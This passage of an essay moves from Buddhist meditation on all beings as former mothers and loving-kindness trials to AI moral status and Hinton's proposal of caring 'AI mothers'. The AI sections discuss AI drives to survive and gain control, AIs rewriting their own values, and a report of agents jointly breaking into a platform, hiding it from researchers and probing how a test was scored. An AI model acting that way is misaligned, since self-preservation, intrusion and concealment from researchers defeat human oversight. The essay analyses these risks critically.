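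(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

This is about 37 percent after a million births and about 1 in 22,000 after ten million. So with enough mixing, the Buddha's cautious claim that such a being is hard to find is about right.

A more serious difficulty is that, by the same reasoning, everyone has a long history of doing harm. Study Buddhism accepts that everybody has been one's enemy, and that a former mother may have eaten her child in another life. Everyone has also been everyone else's mother, so the debts of gratitude might cancel out. The meditator has to choose to dwell on the kindness. That may be wise, since people who dwell on kindness probably treat others better than people who dwell on injuries. But it means the sequence is more a way of producing love than a proof that anyone owes it.

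### Doubts about rebirth and unkind mothers

Study Buddhism treats beginningless rebirth as necessary to the practice because it allows a meditator to see a mosquito as an endless stream of experience that is, for now, a mosquito. Someone who rejects rebirth therefore loses the first step and half of the second. In *The Wish-Fulfilling Golden Sun of the Mahayana Thought Training*, the Tibetan teacher Zopa Rinpoche (1972) gives several reasons to believe that other beings were once our mothers, but the first is the authority of scripture, which won't persuade a sceptic.

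The fourth and fifth steps work fairly well without a belief in rebirth, because a person can wish others happiness without having been their child. The full version of the fifth includes a wish to free them from rebirth, which a sceptic would have to drop. Tibetan Buddhists also teach a method that doesn't depend on former mothers, in which meditators learn to regard other people's happiness as they regard their own. Gosok Rinpoche warns that this method may be too difficult for beginners and recommends that they start with the seven steps. If he is right, the idea that others were once our mothers serves mainly to help beginners start to care about them.

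Buddhist teachers have several replies for people whose mothers were cruel. Many tell Western students to think instead of a father, a friend or anyone else who was kind. The website Study Buddhism calls this helpful but recommends facing the difficult relationship too. It adapts the Fifth Dalai Lama's advice about imperfect spiritual teachers. The meditator admits the mother's faults, discards any that are imaginary or long past, and puts the rest aside for a while to look at her good qualities. The meditator then goes through life in blocks of five or ten years, listing her kindnesses, such as changing nappies and cooking meals. Someone with a short list can still recall that their mother carried them through pregnancy and that somebody must have fed them at night.

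Substituting someone else for the mother is the best of these replies, because the sequence needs a memory of being cared for, and it hardly matters by whom. The appeal to pregnancy is much weaker. Study Buddhism says it is irrelevant whether the mother liked carrying the child, but people usually feel grateful for what others meant to do for them. Someone whose mother beat them can reasonably think that nine months of pregnancy doesn't settle whether they should feel grateful to her.

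Study Buddhism also makes the overly strong claim that people who can't have a healthy relationship with their mother will struggle to love anyone else. A patient in *Loving-Kindness Meditation to Target Affect in Mood Disorders* found it easier to wish well to a neutral or even difficult person than to someone close, because there was less to lose.

### Trials of loving-kindness meditation

In loving-kindness meditation, people silently repeat phrases such as "may you be happy" while thinking of someone. Teachers usually have them begin with themselves or someone they love, then move on to a friend, a neutral person and someone difficult, a little like working through Hierocles' circles in stages.

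Kang, Gray and Dovidio (2014), in *The nondiscriminating heart*, randomly assigned 101 adults, none of them Black or homeless, to six weeks of loving-kindness meditation, six weeks of discussing loving-kindness without practising it, or a waiting list. On a timed test of automatic associations, bias against Black people and homeless people fell only among those who meditated. The views participants openly expressed about Black people and homeless people didn't differ between conditions.

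The discussion group makes this a good design because its members heard the same ideas. Hearing about love for others seems to have done less than an activity built around it, as with the Muslims who lost Pakistan's pilgrimage lottery. But each group had only about 34 people, and nobody measured how participants treated homeless people. Lower stress accounted for part of the change in attitudes towards homeless people, so some participants may simply have become calmer.

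*A meta-analysis and systematic review of the effect of loving-kindness and compassion* (Zhou, Lang and colleagues, 2023) combined the trials that measured anger, hostility, prejudice and similar attitudes. The table gives the average reductions, roughly in standard deviations.

| Type of trial | Number of trials | Reduction | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several weeks, compared with a waiting list | 5 | 0.26 | No |
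| Several weeks, compared with another activity | 3 | 0.16 | Yes |
| One session that included a disliked person | 4 | 0.30 | Borderline |
| One session without a disliked person | 3 | 0.08 | Yes |

These effects are small, and they seem less certain when the comparison group is also given an activity. The last two rows are the most relevant to kinship. If goodwill spread by itself from loved people to disliked ones, leaving out the disliked person should make little difference. The figures suggest that it does make a difference, but with so few trials, the gap between them could be due to chance.

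A more recent meta-analysis, *The effects of loving-kindness interventions on positive and negative mental health outcomes* (2024), covers the meditators' own mental health, so it provides little evidence about their concern for outsiders. *Mindfulness Increases Prosocial Behavior* (Berry and colleagues, 2020) examined actual helping, but after mindfulness training, in which people practise paying attention to the present moment. Across 29 comparisons with 3,100 people, the training raised helpful behaviour by about 0.43 standard deviations. It increased help for people who were suffering but not generosity. Perhaps some of the effect of loving-kindness meditation comes from sitting quietly and paying attention, and would occur without thinking of a loved person.

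In *Brief loving-kindness meditation reduces racial bias*, Stell and Farsides (2016) came close to testing the Tibetan second step. Some of their 69 participants spent four minutes thinking of people who cared deeply for them and then directed good wishes at a photograph of a Black stranger. Their automatic bias against Black people fell, and feelings such as love and gratitude helped to explain the change. Their bias against a racial group that the meditation hadn't targeted did not fall.

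Greater warmth may not produce kinder choices either. In *A brief induction of loving kindness meditation to reduce anti-fat bias*, Lee, Ghanei and Tomiyama (2024) had students read about a shop assistant who refused to serve a customer because of the customer's weight. Some students then spent three minutes writing good wishes to the customer, while others described what had happened. In a second experiment, students also chose either a spa gift card or a weight-loss programme gift card for a group of heavier people. Those who had written good wishes reported more empathy than those who had described the scene, but their odds of choosing the weight-loss card were 4.6 times as high.

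The researchers count that choice as stigmatising. The students may well have seen the card as a gift of good health, and only 33 of 160 chose it, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, mothers sometimes comment on their children's weight, which is a reason for caution in recommending a mother's love for strangers.

Lee and colleagues also varied how close the person was. In their first experiment, with 344 students, they expected good wishes to reduce prejudice more when students imagined the customer as a friend. On a five-point scale, prejudice among students who imagined a friend was 3.24 with good wishes and 3.23 without. Among those who imagined a stranger, it was 3.24 with good wishes and 3.47 without. The difference in the effect of good wishes between friends and strangers fell just short of statistical significance, but it doesn't support the idea that people need to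 begin with someone they love.

No trial seems to have tested whether the order in which meditators direct kindness to people matters. In *Assessing the effect of Loving-Kindness Meditation on pain and social well-being*, a four-week trial by Young, O'Connell and colleagues (2026), everyone who meditated focused on the neutral person before the friend. Researchers could easily test the order by having half the meditators start with their mothers and half with a stranger, having both groups give each person the same amount of attention, and then comparing how much money the groups give to foreigners.

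### Ants, foreigners and the Rohingya

Years of Buddhist practice don't guarantee concern for outsiders. Study Buddhism describes Tibetans who go to great lengths to save an ant on a temple floor but show much less kindness to Indians or foreigners who visit. One explanation it gives is that an ant doesn't talk back. It recommends practising on photographs, then on people in the same room, then on passengers on a bus, because goodwill towards "all sentient beings" can easily remain abstract.

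Myanmar is a much graver example. In 2007 Buddhist monks marched against the military government chanting the *Metta Sutta*. Ten years later, with the support of many of Myanmar's Buddhists, the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. That October Sitagu Sayadaw, one of Myanmar's most respected monks, preached to army officers. He retold a story from an old Sri Lankan chronicle in which a Buddhist king grieves over the huge number of people his army has killed. Enlightened monks comfort him by telling him that only one and a half of the dead count, because the rest weren't Buddhists and were worth no more than beasts.

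Some Buddhists in Myanmar have drawn a hard boundary around fellow believers, even though their scriptures teach that nearly every animal was once one's mother. Nationalist monks had spent years describing Muslims as a threat to Buddhism, and people who feel threatened seem to identify less with humanity. The teaching did widen some people's concern for others. When mobs attacked Muslims in the town of Meiktila in 2013, a Buddhist abbot sheltered hundreds of them in his monastery.

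### Moore's argument from evolution

The American teacher J. Howard Moore had a more favorable view of Buddhist countries, where he thought the Buddha's teaching had "made unnumbered millions mild". In *The Universal Kinship* (1906), he argued that Darwin had given the West a scientific basis for the same doctrine. Skibo writes in *The Universal Kinship (1906)* that Moore's book moves from physical kinship between humans and animals to mental kinship and then to ethics.

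Moore thought that people had long excused cruelty to animals by believing that animals existed for human use. He argued that evolution removed this excuse by showing that all the earth's inhabitants were one family. Moore wrote that a person who regards all human beings as brothers is broader than a patriot but still not broad enough. Frederick Douglass had firmly separated people from animals, but Moore classed human neglect of animals with the ancient Greeks' neglect of non-Greeks. He concluded that killing an ox for meat is murder.

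To get from common ancestry to duty, Moore needs the further premise that relatives owe each other care simply because they are relatives. Applied to all life, that premise gives him the wrong results. Ancestry comes in degrees. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor roughly six or seven million years ago, while humans and trout last shared one more than 400 million years ago. If duties followed descent, they should weaken with distance, and people would have good reason to favour their own species, which is what Moore was arguing against. (Hamilton's relatedness is no help to him either, because it counts only those who are closer than average.)

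Common descent makes plants our relatives too. Moore wrote of the kinship of all organic life, yet he wanted people to load their tables with "the gold and crimson of the fields and orchards" instead of dead animals, so he must have had some other reason for eating plants but not animals. Descent could also exclude a creature that ought to count. An animal from another planet that felt pain would share no ancestor with anyone here, but kicking it would still be wrong. Douglass had made the same point about people when he said that a separate origin would not justify slavery.

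Moore also ranked the members of his universal family, and like the colonial governors who spoke of younger brothers, he looked down on people he called family. CounterPunch's *Racism, Animal Rights and Eugene Debs* (2020) objects to the pseudo-scientific racism in his book, which the socialist leader Eugene Debs carried with him for thousands of miles. Moore called many non-European peoples savages and placed "junglemen" between Europeans and the animals. But he also condemned slavery and insisted that all beings have rights, though not equal ones.

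### Descent and the capacity to suffer

Moore has a better argument that doesn't rely on ancestry. In an earlier chapter he observes that all but perhaps the lowest animals seek pleasant experiences and avoid painful ones. He calls acts good when they help beings get what they seek, and bad when they force on them what they are trying to avoid. He argues that the Golden Rule should cover dogs because harsh words make a dog shrink just as they do a child. He also asks white readers to imagine beings who are as far above them in intelligence as they are above cows, and who see them only as beef. Readers can see what would be wrong with this without knowing whether they are related to those beings.

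The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, rather than whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer built *Animal Liberation* (1975) on the same idea. On this view, an animal's pain counts as much as similar pain in a human being. Any being that can suffer has a moral claim, including an ox or a visitor from another planet, but an apple has none because it can't suffer.

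Evolution still helps in two ways. It removes the excuse that animals were made for people, at least for those who relied on it. It is also evidence about which animals can suffer. Humans and other mammals inherited similar brains and nerves from common ancestors, so a dog that yelps when someone treads on its paw probably feels something like what a person would. This evidence is weaker for octopuses. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so scientists have to rely more on how octopuses behave. If octopuses feel pain, it matters just as much as a dog's, however distantly they are related to us.

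The Tibetan argument avoids Moore's problem with the apple because it bases kinship on minds rather than bodies. Only a being with a mind can have been someone's mother in a past life, so the Buddhist family includes the same beings as Bentham's circle of those that can suffer. Someone who doubts rebirth can therefore reject the claim about past mothers without excluding any being from moral concern.

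An animal's capacity to suffer explains why it has a moral claim, but doesn't always settle who has to meet that claim. A dog and a wild deer can both go hungry, but a woman has a duty to feed her own dog and may usually leave the deer to find its own food. She took the dog in and made it depend on her, much as a parent or foster parent does with a child. Farmers have similar duties to the animals they breed and keep. These duties come from kinship by role, and would be just as binding if dogs and people had no common ancestor.

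## AI systems as children owed care and as parents who give it

Unlike dogs, AI systems have no common ancestor with people, so anyone who calls an AI system family must appeal to a role, such as raising it or depending on it, or to the fact that people made it. Making something isn't enough by itself to establish kinship, since a carpenter isn't the father of a chair. But it is a little like descent, because the maker comes first and explains why the other exists, and many religions treat a creator as a parent.

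Shared ancestry also helps people judge whether an animal feels pain, but Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) observe in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that this inference fails for AI. Because a language model learns from human writing, it can produce the words of someone in pain whether or not it feels anything. People may have to decide how to treat AI systems without knowing whether those systems can suffer.

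### What creators might owe a conscious AI

Eric Schwitzgebel, who prefers Mencian extension to the Golden Rule, wrote *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) with Mara Garza. They start from the principle that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way, and they count psychology and social relationships as relevant, but not biology. They argue that an AI could in principle match human beings in all the relevant ways, and would then deserve similar consideration. Frederick Douglass had similarly argued that a separate origin couldn't justify slavery.

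Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that the makers of such an AI would owe it more than they owe a human stranger. They imagine an owner who builds a robot with a human-like mind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to keep it running. After a couple of years, he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful for the life he gave it. This is a terrible answer, as it would be from a parent who wanted to kill a healthy child. The makers caused the AI to exist and largely determined whether it could be happy, so their position resembles a parent's. Their duties may even be heavier, because parents don't choose what their children will want.

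The argument is convincing, but only part of it depends on kinship. The robot's claim to care, like a pet's, comes from what it can feel, and its history only helps settle who must provide that care. The parent of a large AI system is also hard to identify. Thousands of engineers work on one, investors fund it, and millions of people wrote the text it learned from. Aristotle would have expected each of them to leave its care to the others. The obvious remedy is to give the duties to one named guardian, probably the company that runs the system.

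*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) compares controlling an AI to raising a child. Parents control a newborn almost completely and loosen their control as the child grows, so on this view developers should start with strict alignment and relax it in careful steps negotiated with the AI. Parents can loosen control fairly safely because billions of children have grown up before, and because a grown child is only about as strong as other adults. Neither reason applies to an AI that becomes more powerful than everyone. Developers might one day owe an AI more freedom, but they can't use parenting to decide when to grant it.

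### "Making Kin with the Machines"

In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite apply Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota ideas about kinship with non-humans to AI. They reject the assumption that human flourishing should come before everything else, and want people to treat AI respectfully and reciprocally instead of as a tool or a slave.

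The traditions they draw on lead to different kinds of kinship. The Hawaiian discussion plays on *ʻāina*, the word for the land, which feeds the people who look after it. Cree speakers class things as animate or inanimate. A record player is animate but a radio isn't, and some toys become animate while a child is playing with them. Animate and inanimate things both belong to the circle of kinship. Kite, who is Lakota, starts from stones, which can be ancestors and can speak. Computers contain metals and minerals, so she thinks that anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the mines. This comes close to kinship by descent, since people and machines both come from the earth.

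Not all Indigenous people accept the idea of AI as kin. Pechawis describes raising it at a dinner with mostly Native friends, most of whom opposed it.

The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require solving the problem of consciousness first, because a person can owe respect to a river without believing that it suffers. The duties are also mutual, so an AI that took from people and gave nothing back would be a bad relative. But the essay offers little help with hard conflicts, such as whether a hospital may switch off an AI to save money for its patients. Since people can respect a river and still drink from it, respecting an AI might also allow almost any treatment of it.

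Pasandi and Pasandi also want to avoid the question of consciousness. They would base an AI's moral standing on its capacity for relationships with people, and they describe users who have formed strong attachments to chatbots. When the company behind one of these chatbots, Replika, changed its personality, researchers found that users' mental health suffered. That is a good reason to protect the users but a poor reason to give the chatbot moral standing, because a company can design a product to win affection and would thereby create moral claims. A conscious AI that nobody liked might also have a weaker claim, which is the kind of result that universalism rules out.

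### Pope Leo XIV on rights for AI

Pope Leo XIV wants to reserve rights for human beings. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October 2026, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

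An insurance company whose AI wrongly refused to pay for an operation could, for example, say that the AI was a legal person and should take the blame. But parents owe care to a small child and also answer for much of what the child does. Someone could therefore accept Leo's warning about legal personhood and still agree that the makers of a conscious AI would owe it something.

The deeper disagreement is whether an AI could belong to the family. In *Fratelli tutti*, Pope Francis held that people are brothers because they have one God as their father. On that view, a machine that people made has no obvious place among them. Schwitzgebel and Garza would reply that if the machine could suffer as a person does, leaving it out would be a serious wrong, whoever made it.

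### Whether people include AI in the moral circle

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people routinely exclude AI systems from the moral circle while expressing some concern for the systems' welfare. People are also more likely to think that an AI can do wrong than that it can be wronged.

Pauketat and colleagues then tested what changes this. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people, they described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both, or neither. Each quality increased people's moral consideration for AI in general, sentience more than autonomy, but autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. Reading about one AI therefore affected concern for the whole category, which looks like a mild form of extension. However, participants were responding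 to short descriptions, and expressing concern for an AI requires no sacrifice.

Pasandi and Pasandi cite a 2024 experiment by Ali Ladak and colleagues, in which 1,163 people judged AI systems with different combinations of features. People were more likely to grant an AI moral consideration if it had a physical body, behaved helpfully, made independent decisions or expressed emotion. Helpfulness seems an odd basis for moral consideration, since babies deserve it without helping anyone.

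Nobody seems to have tested how family words affect people's attitudes toward AI. The results on sentience and autonomy suggest that calling an AI a "child", which implies feelings and little independence, might increase concern without much increasing fear. Calling it a "mother" implies feelings and much more independence, which could increase both. Researchers could describe the same AI to different groups as a child, a colleague or a product, then ask participants to give up some of their payment to keep it running. They would also need to measure how much participants gave to a human stranger, because people might give the AI money that they would otherwise have given to the stranger.

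### Hinton's proposal for AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks AI will become much more intelligent than people. He thinks people will survive only if AI cares for them as a mother cares for her baby.

Hinton presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his premise that any smart AI will soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, because both help with almost any task. Technology companies hope to keep AI submissive, but Hinton thinks it will get round them. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan reports that he compared this to an adult bribing a three-year-old with candy. Hinton therefore looked for a case in which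 a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and said the only one we have is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

Hinton has continued to describe AI as a mother since then. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." TechCentral.ie reports that he favours "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because nobody can fire their mother. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that in November 2025 someone asked him whether work on the idea had begun. "Not really," he said, and added, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself."

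By the autumn of 2026 Geoffrey Hinton sounded more worried. In September he said that current systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not human well-being (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he told the Guardian that people are "creating alien beings" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*), a phrase that fits awkwardly with the hope that AI will care for people as a mother does. A week later, at a science festival in Tenerife, he said that developers should make AI systems "so they really care about us" and that otherwise "we're toast" (EconoTimes, 2026, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*). Three days after that, in Vienna, he again used the comparison with a mother and child. In November he complained that people were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet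 with superintelligent AI (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

Hinton's image illustrates well that greater intelligence doesn't by itself lead to domination, because what a being does with its intelligence depends on what it wants. For the same reason, a smart AI could understand perfectly well what people meant by a request and still not care. This matters for one of Hinton's own examples, in which a moderately intelligent AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

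Hinton's proposal includes almost nothing about training, and he admitted at Ai4 that he didn't know how to implement it technically. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied with an idea closer to engineering. According to illuminem, he would hard-wire empathy and submission to humans into AI systems. Hinton thinks the submission will fail.

### Teaching an AI to care

Training an AI to love is difficult partly because nobody can define love precisely enough. *The Godfather's Warning and the Missing Blueprint*, a forum post, argues that a developer who tries will get a system that satisfies the definition instead of one that does what the developer wanted. The objection is a little too strong, since evolution produced loving mothers without a definition, and neural networks learn many things that nobody can define, such as what makes a face look tired. It is harder to check whether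 an AI cares, because one that has only learned to sound caring could give the same answers for a long time.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares the replies of a language model given extra training on compassion with those of an ordinary version. When asked how to convince humans to give AI more autonomy, the ordinary model rambled about humanity's destructive nature, while the compassionate one talked about understanding human needs. The second reply is nicer to read, but it doesn't show what the model would do if caring conflicted with its task.

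Csaba Balogh built a toy world to study that conflict. He argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, so he has one neural network, the mother, raise another. People in this world sometimes ask for water, and the child network must serve them within two steps. It can also earn rewards from its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game. Sometimes the water is poisoned. With two steps left, the child can avoid harm only by replacing the water and serving it on the next step, but it could also hand over the poisoned water or keep playing until it was too late to help safely.

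Balogh proves that if a network's goal and information leave out what happens to the thirsty person, it will learn the same behaviour whichever actions hurt people, so care has to come from outside the network's own goal. If that care is only a 50-point penalty for neglecting a thirsty person, the network will fetch the water when the game is worth 10 points but keep playing when it is worth 200. Balogh's network instead has a veto that removes the harmful options before it compares rewards, so no reward can lead it to choose one of them. Once the mother had left, networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

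This result is useful because it turns "care about us more than it cares about itself" into something a program can do. But people wrote the list of harms, the world had only 27 kinds of situation that mattered for care, and the network couldn't tamper with its own veto. Balogh has no general result on whether a network that could remove its veto would keep it. A real AI would also have to work out from ordinary speech who needs help and what would hurt them.

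This goal is in tension with what people might owe to AI. In a later paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza argued that designers of a human-like AI should give it self-respect and shouldn't make it eager to sacrifice itself for trivial human benefits. An AI that puts every human need above its own is close to what they object to. If it is conscious, its makers would be bad parents who had raised a child to be their servant. The objection disappears if the AI isn't conscious, so developers who want devoted AI have a reason to avoid making it conscious.

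### How far human mothers support the comparison

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard rejects Hinton's proposal because a mother's care depends on hormones and brain mechanisms that computers lack. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes a reply in Psychology Today that agrees with him but adds a further problem, that AI can only simulate emotions strategically. People who want to stay alive may not mind whether an AI feels tender as long as it reliably protects them, but hormones help make a mother's care reliable, and nobody has found a substitute for them.

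Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether maternal instinct exists, citing the journalist Chelsea Conaboy. She argues that women don't have a ready-made instinct and that parents of either sex develop the ability to care by looking after a baby. Her argument would help Hinton a little, because if care develops through a role, it needn't depend on sex or biology, and an AI might learn it through practice. But Hinton also told the Las Vegas audience that mothers feel social pressure to look after their babies as well as instinct, and an AI more powerful than everyone else might not feel much pressure.

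Evolutionary biology raises a more basic problem. Kin selection favours a mother's care for her baby, but even so their interests differ. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers worked out how. Let b be what an infant gains from more milk and c what its future full siblings lose because their mother had less to give them. A mother is equally related to all her children (0.5), so selection favours a mother who gives the milk when

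0.5b > 0.5c, or b > c

The infant counts its own gain in full and its siblings' loss at half, so selection favours an infant who demands the milk when

b > 0.5c

If the milk benefits the infant by 3 but deprives its siblings of 4, the infant should scream for it and the mother should refuse. A baby therefore controls its mother only within limits, which can be harsh. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented mothers in many societies who abandoned newborns when food or help was short.

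Hinton, by contrast, says that a mother's care is unconditional and that she wants the best for her child whatever its abilities, according to Zhao (2025). He could answer the biologists by saying that he needs mothers only as proof that a weaker being can guide a stronger one, and that designers can leave out the abandonment. This is a fair answer, but it means that mothers show only that such care is possible, and are little evidence of how likely it is in a being that evolution never shaped to care for anyone.

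A superintelligent AI that cared for people would be genetically unrelated to them, as a warbler is to the cuckoo chick it raises. Unlike the warbler, the AI would know that they aren't its children, and its care would have to continue despite that knowledge, as the care of adoptive parents does.

### Babies who never grow up

Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem in the wrong way. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, which babies don't have much of. (Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, proposed collaborative relationships between people and AI instead, which sounds more like siblings.)

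The psychologist Alison Gopnik's account of caregiving supports Li's worry. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, summarises her view that a good caregiver helps the other person become able to act independently, rather than aiming at a fixed result. A mother who still tied her son's shoelaces when he was thirty would be failing him. Rousse fears that AI could do something similar to everyone. If it writes people's arguments, arranges their meetings and removes every uncertainty, they lose the practice through which they find out what they care about.

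An AI mother couldn't avoid the problem by overruling people for their own good. Brian Christian, a writer on AI whose work Rousse also discusses, points out that carers often refuse what someone wants now to help them flourish in the long term. A toddler's mother does this, but she expects him to grow up and judge for himself. Humans would never catch up with a superintelligence, so its authority would have no natural end. Colonial governors used the same idea when they called other nations their younger brothers.

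Hinton seems to accept much of this. He said in September 2026 that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people to get things done. If so, the baby isn't really in control of the mother. He could reply that being a well-kept baby is better than being dead, and he has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. That risk is a strong reason to want AI to care about people, but a weaker reason to treat the mother as the ideal. A carer who also wanted people to run their own lives would be safer and better.

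### Rewriting the maternal instinct

A superintelligent AI may be able to change its own code, so it could remove its care for people. Hinton replied in August 2025 that most AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they wouldn't want people to die. Zhao reports that Hinton expanded on this in December, saying that a mother's life might be easier if she switched off her instinct, but most mothers would refuse because it would harm the child.

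The reasoning is sound for deliberate changes. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a rational AI would protect its goals, because it judges any change by the goals it already has. Similarly, a father who loves his daughter won't take a pill that makes him happy but indifferent to her. But the argument depends on the AI already caring in the right way, since an AI with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare would protect that idea just as firmly. It also doesn't cover accidents. An AI could unintentionally damage its care for people while rewriting itself to plan faster, or its makers could do so through further training. And no mother has ever been able to edit her instincts, so nobody knows what mothers would do if they could.

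The word "most" is also worrying, because if 1,000 superintelligent systems existed and 99 percent kept caring for people, ten wouldn't. Hinton answers that other advanced AIs would have to restrain a rogue mother. They might succeed if they were stronger together, but they would have to protect people while they fought and the rogue wouldn't, which would give it an advantage. Hinton seems less certain now. In Tenerife he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last once it could modify its own code.

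### Whom a caring AI would favour

Mothers also love their own children more than other people's. If only one hospital bed is left, a mother will usually try to get it for her son, even if another child is sicker. An AI with a mother's feelings would have to treat somebody as its child, and Hinton doesn't specify who that would be when he talks of "us".

| Whom the AI treats as its child | Who might lose |
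|---|---|
| Its user | Anyone whose interests conflict with the user's |
| The company or government that made it | Its users, its maker's rivals and the public |
| All human beings | Animals, and other AI systems if they can suffer |
| Other AI systems | Human beings |

The first two rows would be boundary shifts with a very powerful parent inside the boundary. A billion people with a devoted AI mother each might be worse off than with a billion fair-minded assistants, because each mother would try to put her own child ahead of the others. Hinton clearly means the third row. But a mother of eight billion people isn't much like a mother, and "universal concern" better describes what he wants.

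Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists principles that a sentient superintelligence might adopt. He has little confidence that favouring one's own bloodline would be among them, since it has biological roots, and he concludes that humanity probably couldn't claim special treatment for having created AI. He thinks it much more likely that AI would put its own kind first, though he acknowledges that these are guesses.

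People created AI, so if they are family to it at all, they are its parents. Grown children often look after a frail parent and respect the parent's wishes even when they know better, a model Hinton overlooked when he said there was only one. Confucian filial piety would therefore suit the history of AI better than motherhood does, and it would let people keep their dignity. But Van Belle doesn't expect AI to feel a duty to its parents either, and many human children neglect theirs.

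The evidence so far comes from systems that may have no feelings. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) placed AI agents with different moral outlooks in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Some cared only about themselves, some only about relatives, some about those who shared their concern for others, and some about everyone. Across 20 runs, the last two types survived most consistently and the selfish agents did badly, which suggests that wider concern needn't be a handicap. The agents who cared only about relatives exploited everyone else, but they were following instructions, so the study can't show that family feeling makes AI hostile to outsiders.

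Other results bear on whether AI systems favour one another. Walter Laurito and colleagues found in 2025 that language models tended to prefer product descriptions and other texts written by language models to those written by people, though the models could simply have been favouring a familiar style. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the AI platform Hugging Face and hid what they were doing from researchers. The independent evaluator METR judged that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. The agents cooperated against people's wishes without any sign of family feeling, so a lack of loyalty among AIs would not guarantee safety.

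AI systems have something like descent. Balogh cites work by Cloud and colleagues in which a model trained on another's outputs, such as lists of numbers, picked up a trait that the outputs never mentioned. This happened only when the two models shared a base model or behaved very similarly. A caring AI mother might pass on her care to her successors in this way, but an AI could pass on hostility just as easily. And if an AI favoured its relatives by descent, those relatives would be models with the same base, not human beings.
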